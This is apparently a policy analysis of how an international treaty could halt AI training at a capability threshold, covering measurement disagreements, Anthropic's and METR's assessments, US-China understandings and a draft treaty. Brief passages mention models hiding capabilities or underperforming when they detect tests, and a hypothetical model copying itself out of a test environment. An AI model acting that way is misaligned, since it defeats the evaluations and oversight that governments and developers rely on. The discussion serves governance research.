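
Let θ be the model's true ability and T the level at which the halt begins. Each state runs its own tests, and each gets a result equal to θ plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so about two-thirds of results fall within σ of the truth. A state declares the trigger met if its result is above T. The probability that it does so is

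p = Φ((θ − T)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The states disagree when one declares the trigger met and the other does not. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p).

When true ability is exactly at the threshold, p is one half and the states disagree 50 percent of the time. Half a σ above it, p is about 0.69 and they disagree about 43 percent of the time.

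Now suppose each state leans towards the answer it prefers. The developing state wants strong evidence before it gives up a lead, so it demands a result above T + σ. The rival state is worried and accepts any result above T − σ. At the threshold, the developing state declares the trigger met with probability 0.16 and the rival with probability 0.84, so they disagree about 73 percent of the time. In nearly all of those cases, the rival thinks training must stop and the developing state does not.

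| True ability | Disagreement if both use T | Disagreement if they use T + σ and T − σ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | 50% | 73% |
| T + 0.5σ | 43% | 67% |
| T + σ | 27% | 50% |
| T + 2σ | 4% | 16% |

For safety, the developing state's error rate matters more than how often the states disagree, because only the developing state can stop its training. When true ability is σ above the threshold T, the developing state misses the trigger 16 percent of the time if its cutoff is T, and half the time if its cutoff is T + σ. When true ability is σ below the threshold, a rival with a cutoff of T − σ wrongly declares the trigger met half the time, and any countermeasure it then takes is unlawful.

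The model also gives an estimate of how long a dispute might last. Suppose that training continues, ability rises steadily, and each state's error stays the same from test to test, as it might if the error comes from the choice of tests. The average gap between the two declarations is then about 1.13σ of progress, or 2.1σ with the divergent standards. If σ equals six months of progress, the gap is about seven months in the first case and just over a year in the second. Faster progress would shorten the dispute, but the developing state's AI would gain just as much ability before both sides agreed.

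### Where the model is too simple

The percentages are only illustrative, because nobody knows how large σ is for an ability like this one. The assumption that the errors are independent is also doubtful, since both states would probably use some of the same public tests. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, disagreement at the threshold would fall from 50 to 33 percent, but the states would also be more likely to miss the trigger together.

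The rival state probably also measures capability less accurately, because the developing state can test models that its companies have not released. If a model's true capability is one of the developing state's σ above the threshold, the chance that the two states disagree is 27 percent when their σ are equal and 41 percent when the rival's is three times as large.

Errors also don't have to average out to zero. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes. If a model performs below its ability when it detects a test, both states would underestimate its capabilities.

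The biggest simplification is that θ is a single number. A state can reduce random error by testing more often. But if one state measures lines of code and the other measures good research ideas, further testing will only make each more certain of its own answer.

### One threshold and several answers

The closest real counterpart to the invented trigger is in Anthropic's own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. One way to meet its threshold for automated research is for the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings what would previously have taken two, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. This test is more precise than the treaty sentence, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how applying it produced a series of different answers in about three months.

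In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the private version and calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

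On 2 November Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on the published documents, that the company already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study and had not seen the unredacted report. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

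These answers conflict less than they seem to. The August report covered models up to mid-July, while Cotra was judging progress up to October. The statement of 9 November was about one model, and the next day's was about the company's overall direction. The policy allows the company to count what it expects as well as what it observes. The words "once a model can" in the treaty sentence arguably exclude forecasts, so a government in Anthropic's position could have made the same forecast and kept training.

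Anthropic could settle the matter on 10 November because it owns the policy. It had already revised this threshold once that year. Under the *Jaworzina* principle, whoever can change a rule can settle what it means. The state developing the model cannot change the treaty alone, so its announcement that the model had not met the trigger would bind nobody else.

The answers also varied because the pace of progress is hard to measure. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records and interviewing about fifteen employees, and most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the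 Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. The threshold was two, so the main estimate of 1.9 put Anthropic in the range where, in the simple model, two honest evaluators would disagree almost half the time.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Cotra shows how this could be consistent with the overall pace of progress only doubling. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn require experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a simple economic model where these two inputs matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square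 of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's guess to about ten times, though she stresses that this is very uncertain. But a treaty that set its trigger at a fivefold speed-up, without specifying what had to speed up, would have let both sides cite METR's report.

### Tests that rank the same models differently

Even a single evaluator can get different answers about whether a trigger has been reached, depending on the measure it uses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, merges many tests into one index, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level in November 2026. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes how Epoch also gave six models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent,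 and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. If a treaty set the trigger at 75 percent on the graded tasks, Fable 5.2 would meet it and GPT-6.2 Astra would not, whereas a trigger based on the index would treat them alike.

The graded tasks are closer to what the treaty sentence describes because they are real research assignments, though they come from one organisation with its own standards. None of the six models did any task as well as Epoch expects of its employees. This result is good evidence for a developing state that reads "carry out" to mean expert work, and it dates from the same month Anthropic decided it had met its own threshold.

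Companies have also argued about which measure to use. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure anything a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where it practises tasks such as coding and solving science problems.

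*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, gives figures that rank two OpenAI models differently depending on the measure. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss than o3 (about 0.876 against about 0.902), but o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index (149 against 137). A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, while one based on the index would have stopped o3 first. Each company also measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out, so two states could not compare their companies' figures directly. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which limit the industry adopts, but its objection holds for OpenAI's own models.

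A single company's statements can also support both sides of a dispute over whether a trigger has been reached. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in late November that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements may be true, because AI could be contributing a great deal while other sources of progress slow down. A ministry that wanted to continue training would quote the October statement, and a rival would quote the November one to argue that the trigger had been reached.

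### What the rival state can see

The rival state would have much less evidence than METR had. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that its rate of progress has not changed, apart from one jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. A rival that tested only released models might therefore not be worried, even if the developing state's own engineers thought they had met the trigger. This reverses the roles in the simple model, where the rival is the alarmed party.

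Spies might correct that impression, but so far outsiders have made large mistakes about quantities that seem easier to measure than ability. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took this as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models may need less hardware than the monitors assume. Another user replied that the strongest models could still be among those that used more. Either way, a rival that uses those estimates to infer what a data centre can produce would tend to underestimate smaller data centres.

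The developing state could let its rival examine the evidence, but it has reasons not to. Even METR, which Anthropic chose to give access, could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic thought the details could help other developers speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a rival might see everything and still reach a different conclusion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that a state testing another's model must first confirm that it has been given the right one, and that the science of such tests is still at an early stage.

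Agreement between the developer and an outside evaluator can also be fragile. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research, it agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the company's evidence alone. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of reports that the model had automated an important field of research.

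In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) likewise agreed, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic's models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training methods. A state developing AI and its rival could agree for years that the risk was low, on the same basis. Once a model came close to the trigger, they would lose that basis and have to judge each other's safeguards, which they had never needed to agree on.

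## What current AI agreements and proposals say about who decides

No state has yet promised another to stop training AI at a given level of ability, so no government has had to decide whether to let someone else judge if a model has reached that level. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, agreed in 2026 to set up a standing dialogue on AI, but what they have announced leaves each country to make almost every judgement itself. Researchers' proposals go further. One recent proposal is a full draft treaty, and another is about when the limits in such a treaty should end.

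### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. On the second day, President Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But the two countries had just held talks on AI, Roytburg (2026) reported that day in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

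After the talks, each government published its own list of results, and both lists include a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs, but reported that analysts hoped the new working groups would keep disputes from escalating.

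The two governments' short texts differ in wording. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that will next meet "by" November, and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue" that will meet "in" November, and a channel for "AI incidents". According to CBS News, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text never uses the term.

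The difference is harmless as long as "super intelligence" is only the Trump administration's name for AI. It could matter in a treaty, because researchers usually reserve the term for systems far beyond human ability. Depending on which meaning applies, a duty to report "SI incidents" might cover every serious chatbot failure or nothing that has happened so far. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention helps an interpreter reconcile two official texts of one treaty, but it does not apply to two separate announcements like these.

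Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. If a model at an American company copied itself out of a test environment, the American government would decide whether China needed to know. If it said nothing, China could not point to a broken rule. The channel still has some use because, like the Standing Consultative Commission under the ABM Treaty, it lets each side raise suspicions privately.

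The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition". The same day he said that he opposed strong regulations to control the technology and would not allow them. Because the two leaders did not define "minimum guardrails", either government could let its companies carry on as before and claim that its guardrails were the minimum.

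The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes three versions of it from one interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

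These are three different rules. An AI system that decided by itself to destroy a single truck would break the first but probably not the second. A system that picked thousands of targets after a general had ordered the offensive would comply with the third. A human might be "involved" by studying each target for an hour or by pressing a button every few seconds. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

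### Whether any of this is legally binding

A promise between states can bind them without a title or a signature. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to a spoken assurance by its foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, who had told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. So the informality of the Shenzhen meeting does not settle whether a promise made there is binding.

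But Ihlen had said what his government would do, in terms a court could apply, while thinking that guardrails are good is an opinion. The understanding on military AI comes closer to a promise because it describes conduct, but "should" is the verb governments normally use for political commitments. A Treasury Secretary's television account of someone else's conversation is also weak evidence that two states meant to bind themselves. Probably none of the 2026 understandings creates a legal duty to limit AI.

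If so, when one government ignores them, the other can respond only with retorsion, such as withholding technology it never promised to sell. The United States was already withholding technology for other reasons. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

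AI companies' promises about pace are no substitute for obligations between states. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Even if both companies wrote a slowdown into their safety policies, China could not invoke those policies against the United States, and either company could revise its own. A treaty can address this by making each state answerable for the companies on its territory.

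### A draft treaty with two vetoes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each party not to develop artificial superintelligence and to keep every organisation within its jurisdiction from doing so. The writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign their draft.

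The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the draft limits computing power instead. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and requires approval for runs above 10^22.

If a developer breaks these limits without authorisation, one clause requires everyone to assume that it aims to create superintelligence. Under the *Lotus* principle, the acting state gets the benefit of the doubt, but under this clause a state that has exceeded the limit cannot defend itself by arguing that its model is harmless.

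An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the treaty and decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would do the daily work, and any Council member could veto the body's decisions. The effect of a disagreement between the two governments would depend on its subject.

| Decision | Who takes it | If the United States and China disagree |
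| --- | --- | --- |
| Start a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Inspectors from both countries, in writing | The run does not start |
| Pause a run that shows worrying abilities | The technical body | Either government can veto the pause |
| Tighten a limit in an emergency | The Director-General | The change lapses after thirty days |
| Change a limit permanently | The Council, on the technical body's proposal | The old limit stands |

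The first two rows have opposite effects. An objection from either side prevents training from starting. Once training is under way, the technical body can order a pause, but the government whose company is training the model can apparently cancel that order. Dangerous abilities may well appear during training, so the veto protects the developer when a pause matters most. Requiring the inspectors to renew their approval at fixed points during a run could fix this, because silence or disagreement would then stop the run.

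The draft relies on the parties to find violations. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to verify and enforce compliance in parallel, and they cite the INF Treaty as a precedent for leaving this to each side. A party that discovers an excessive training run must report it to the technical body and "halt" it. The clause does not say whether this covers a run in another country. It probably does not, because the surrounding text concerns each party's own jurisdiction, but a government that wanted to sabotage a rival's data centre could cite the literal words as permission.

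Parties may also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the Council must approve it. If the Council's consensus rule applies to these decisions, the United States could block an inspection of an American data centre, much as a permanent member can block a Security Council investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it, and the accused state has no vote.

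What one party may do alone is the most sensitive question in any such treaty. The draft commits the parties to a dispute resolution process meant to minimise "unnecessary Protective Actions", which implies that some protective actions will go ahead. The paper describes diplomacy and economic sanctions as the first steps, followed by other means of disrupting or slowing a dangerous project.

The Council could not condemn the United States or China, because the accused could refuse consensus. If one of them suspected the other of a violation, it would probably have to act on its own finding. The treaty would give it far better evidence than Washington had about the 9M729 missile, but it would still be liable under the ordinary rules if the finding was wrong. A state outside the treaty would keep all its rights, including the right not to be attacked.

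### Who decides that the limits can end

A treaty that stops AI development also needs a way to let it resume. Finke examined eight existing arrangements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement, and found that none sets out criteria that the parties must meet before they can safely end it entirely. Some had an end date instead, such as START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, which was to last fifteen years.

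Several of the AI agreements and proposals specify how a state can leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a self-judging withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in 1993, took it back before the notice period ended, and gave notice again in 2003. Although the clause let North Korea judge for itself whether it had grounds to leave, many other parties don't recognise the withdrawal. The United States considers North Korea still bound and in violation.

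Finke distinguishes a termination condition, which ends an agreement permanently, from a relaxation condition, which raises the limit and so moves the agreement to its next phase. He says a good relaxation condition should above all be accurate, meaning that it tracks whether the danger has fallen. After that, it should leave states enough sovereignty, be easy to verify, and have a successful precedent. These aims conflict. For example, progress in AI safety is a much better indicator of whether the danger has fallen than the passage of five years, but it is harder to verify.

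His recommendation combines several of the options:

- The limits last five years. During that time the parties set up a new organisation, which proposes the relaxation conditions and determines whether they have been met.
- The conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic effects on society.
- The parties have to agree to the conditions. If they can't, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
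- A party may withdraw because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

He bases the four months on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a leading AI data centre. If a state outside the agreement started building one, the members would have time to leave and stay ahead. But a member that judges for itself what counts as extraordinary can also use the clause to leave after its own model has reached a trigger. Even a perfect finding by an independent body would then hold it back for only four months.

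The five-year term has a similar weakness, because the limits presumably end if the parties can't agree on the conditions and one of them refuses the extension. By contrast, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the limits stay in place if a party refuses to agree. That is safer if one expects the danger to remain, but it lets a single government keep the limits after everyone else thinks the danger has passed. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties might be allowed to agree on behalf of all, which would reduce the problem in an agreement among many states but not in one between two.

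### Counting operations instead of judging ability

These proposals contain or suggest four ways to leave less to each state's own judgement. The simplest is to limit something easier to measure, such as computing power, instead of the ability that worries people. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Finke also considers limits based on ability, such as a ban on AI that could perform a large share of today's mental work, but prefers a computing limit because it is easier to verify.

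A limit on operations would remove many of the arguments about the invented treaty sentence. The draft counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, so a state could not continue training by calling it something else. It also specifies how to count operations at different numerical precisions, and it requires any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

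But a fixed limit on computing operations would restrict AI abilities less each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations after Finke's five years would achieve what takes 3^5 = 243 times as many operations today, or about 2.4 × 10^26. That is about 80 times what DeepSeek-V3 took and, by Kaplan's account, more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

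In response, the draft bans research that would make training more efficient, but research can't be measured by counting, as computing operations can. Someone has to decide whether a paper on faster medical imaging also advances superintelligence, which is the kind of judgement the numerical limit was meant to avoid.

Compliance with a numerical limit can also be hard to check from outside. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a case where a figure prevents disputes over wording. It did prevent them, but in the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap. Many seismologists thought the American estimates were too high because shock waves travel differently through the rock under the Soviet test site. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own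 test site.

### A shared fact-finder without legal powers

The 1988 experiment gave both governments better and more similar evidence without giving either authority over the other. An AI treaty could do the same with a joint laboratory that tests a model developed by one state and gives both governments the results. Each would keep its right to interpret the treaty, so the laboratory would be much easier to accept than a court.

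In the earlier model of two states with imperfect tests, averaging their results reduces the error. If the true ability is σ above the threshold, a state relying on its own test declares the trigger met 84 percent of the time, and averaging raises this to 92 percent. If the ability is σ below the threshold, averaging cuts false alarms from 16 to 8 percent. The gains are smaller if the two states' errors are correlated because they use some of the same tests. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging gives 88 and 12 percent.

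A government would also find it harder to ignore a result it had helped produce. It could still reject the result, but it would have to explain to its allies, and perhaps its legislature, what was wrong with a test it had approved.

A joint laboratory does not help if the states disagree about what "most AI research" means, because it would have nothing definite to test. It also needs access to code and data. The draft lets the technical body examine these under supervision and forbids inspectors to take storage devices away, which may reassure a government about theft. But the inspectors would still learn things that a developer wants to protect, as METR did at Anthropic.

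The appointment process is a less obvious weakness in the draft. The Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, by consensus, so one government could refuse every successor and leave the technical body without a head. The United States disabled the WTO's Appellate Body in a similar way, by blocking appointments to it. A clause letting the incumbent stay until the Council agrees on a replacement would prevent this with almost no downside.

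### An expert council

Experts could go further and judge whether AI development is safe. Finke considers requiring the parties to get a council's approval before raising the limits, and points out that the council's usefulness depends on the question they ask it.

They might ask for the probability that unrestricted development would cause human extinction in the next 25 years. That addresses the main fear directly, but nobody can check the answer. A government may also care more about other risks, such as mass unemployment, or accept more danger than the council would. States that foresee these problems will be reluctant to sign.

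The parties could instead give the council a list of technical problems to mark as solved or unsolved. The council could judge this more easily, but it would also be more likely to get it wrong. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none found a way to do so on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. A council that had raised the limits after the first result would have had to reverse its decision within a week. Companies would also work hard to meet whatever condition the council set, whether or not this made their models safer.

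A council seems better suited to lifting a halt than to starting one. If experts disagree for a year about whether to lift a halt, the limits stay in force and some benefits of AI are delayed, whereas training would continue for that year if they had to agree before a halt could begin.

### Whose declaration counts

Under the last remedy, each state still judges for itself, but the treaty sets in advance what happens when they disagree. It could require training to stop if either state declares the trigger met, or only if both do. In the same simple model, with unbiased and independent tests, the two rules perform as follows.

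| Rule | Halts wrongly when ability is σ below the threshold | Halts rightly when ability is σ above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developing state decides alone | 16% | 84% |
| Either may trigger | 29% | 97% |
| Both must agree | 2.5% | 71% |
| The average of both results decides | 8% | 92% |

Letting either state trigger the halt, rather than requiring both to agree, raises the rates of wrongful and rightful halts by about 27 percentage points each. If a halt is as likely to be warranted as not, the choice between the rules depends only on whether a wrongful halt is worse than missing a warranted one. People who fear a catastrophe will choose to let either state trigger the halt, while those who think the danger is exaggerated will choose to require both to agree.

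But if the states lean towards the answers they want, in opposite directions, each rule comes close to letting one state decide alone. Suppose again that the developing state demands a result σ above the threshold and its rival accepts a result σ below it. When the true ability is σ above the threshold, "both must agree" stops training only 49 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the developing state decided alone. The rival almost always agrees to a halt in that situation, so requiring its agreement makes little difference. When the true ability is σ below the threshold, "either may trigger" wrongly halts training 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the rival decided alone.

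A rival that is behind has a reason to abuse the "either may trigger" rule, since a halt freezes the leader. It has less reason if the halt also stops its own training. Finke mentions, but does not count on, a technical scheme in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop the machines by withholding its key. Abuse is a greater danger under this scheme because a false declaration would take effect even if no one believed it.

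As a compromise, either state could trigger a short halt, perhaps thirty days like the Director-General's emergency changes. The halt would continue only if the average of both states' test results was above the threshold. With unbiased tests, if a model's ability is σ below the threshold, this rule produces a lasting wrongful halt 8 percent of the time and a needless thirty-day pause another 21 percent. If its ability is σ above the threshold, a lasting halt follows 92 percent of the time. The states would have to agree on the tests and the threshold before either had a model close to it, and let the joint laboratory run the tests. Otherwise a government could adjust its own results after seeing the first ones, and would again be judging its own obligations.
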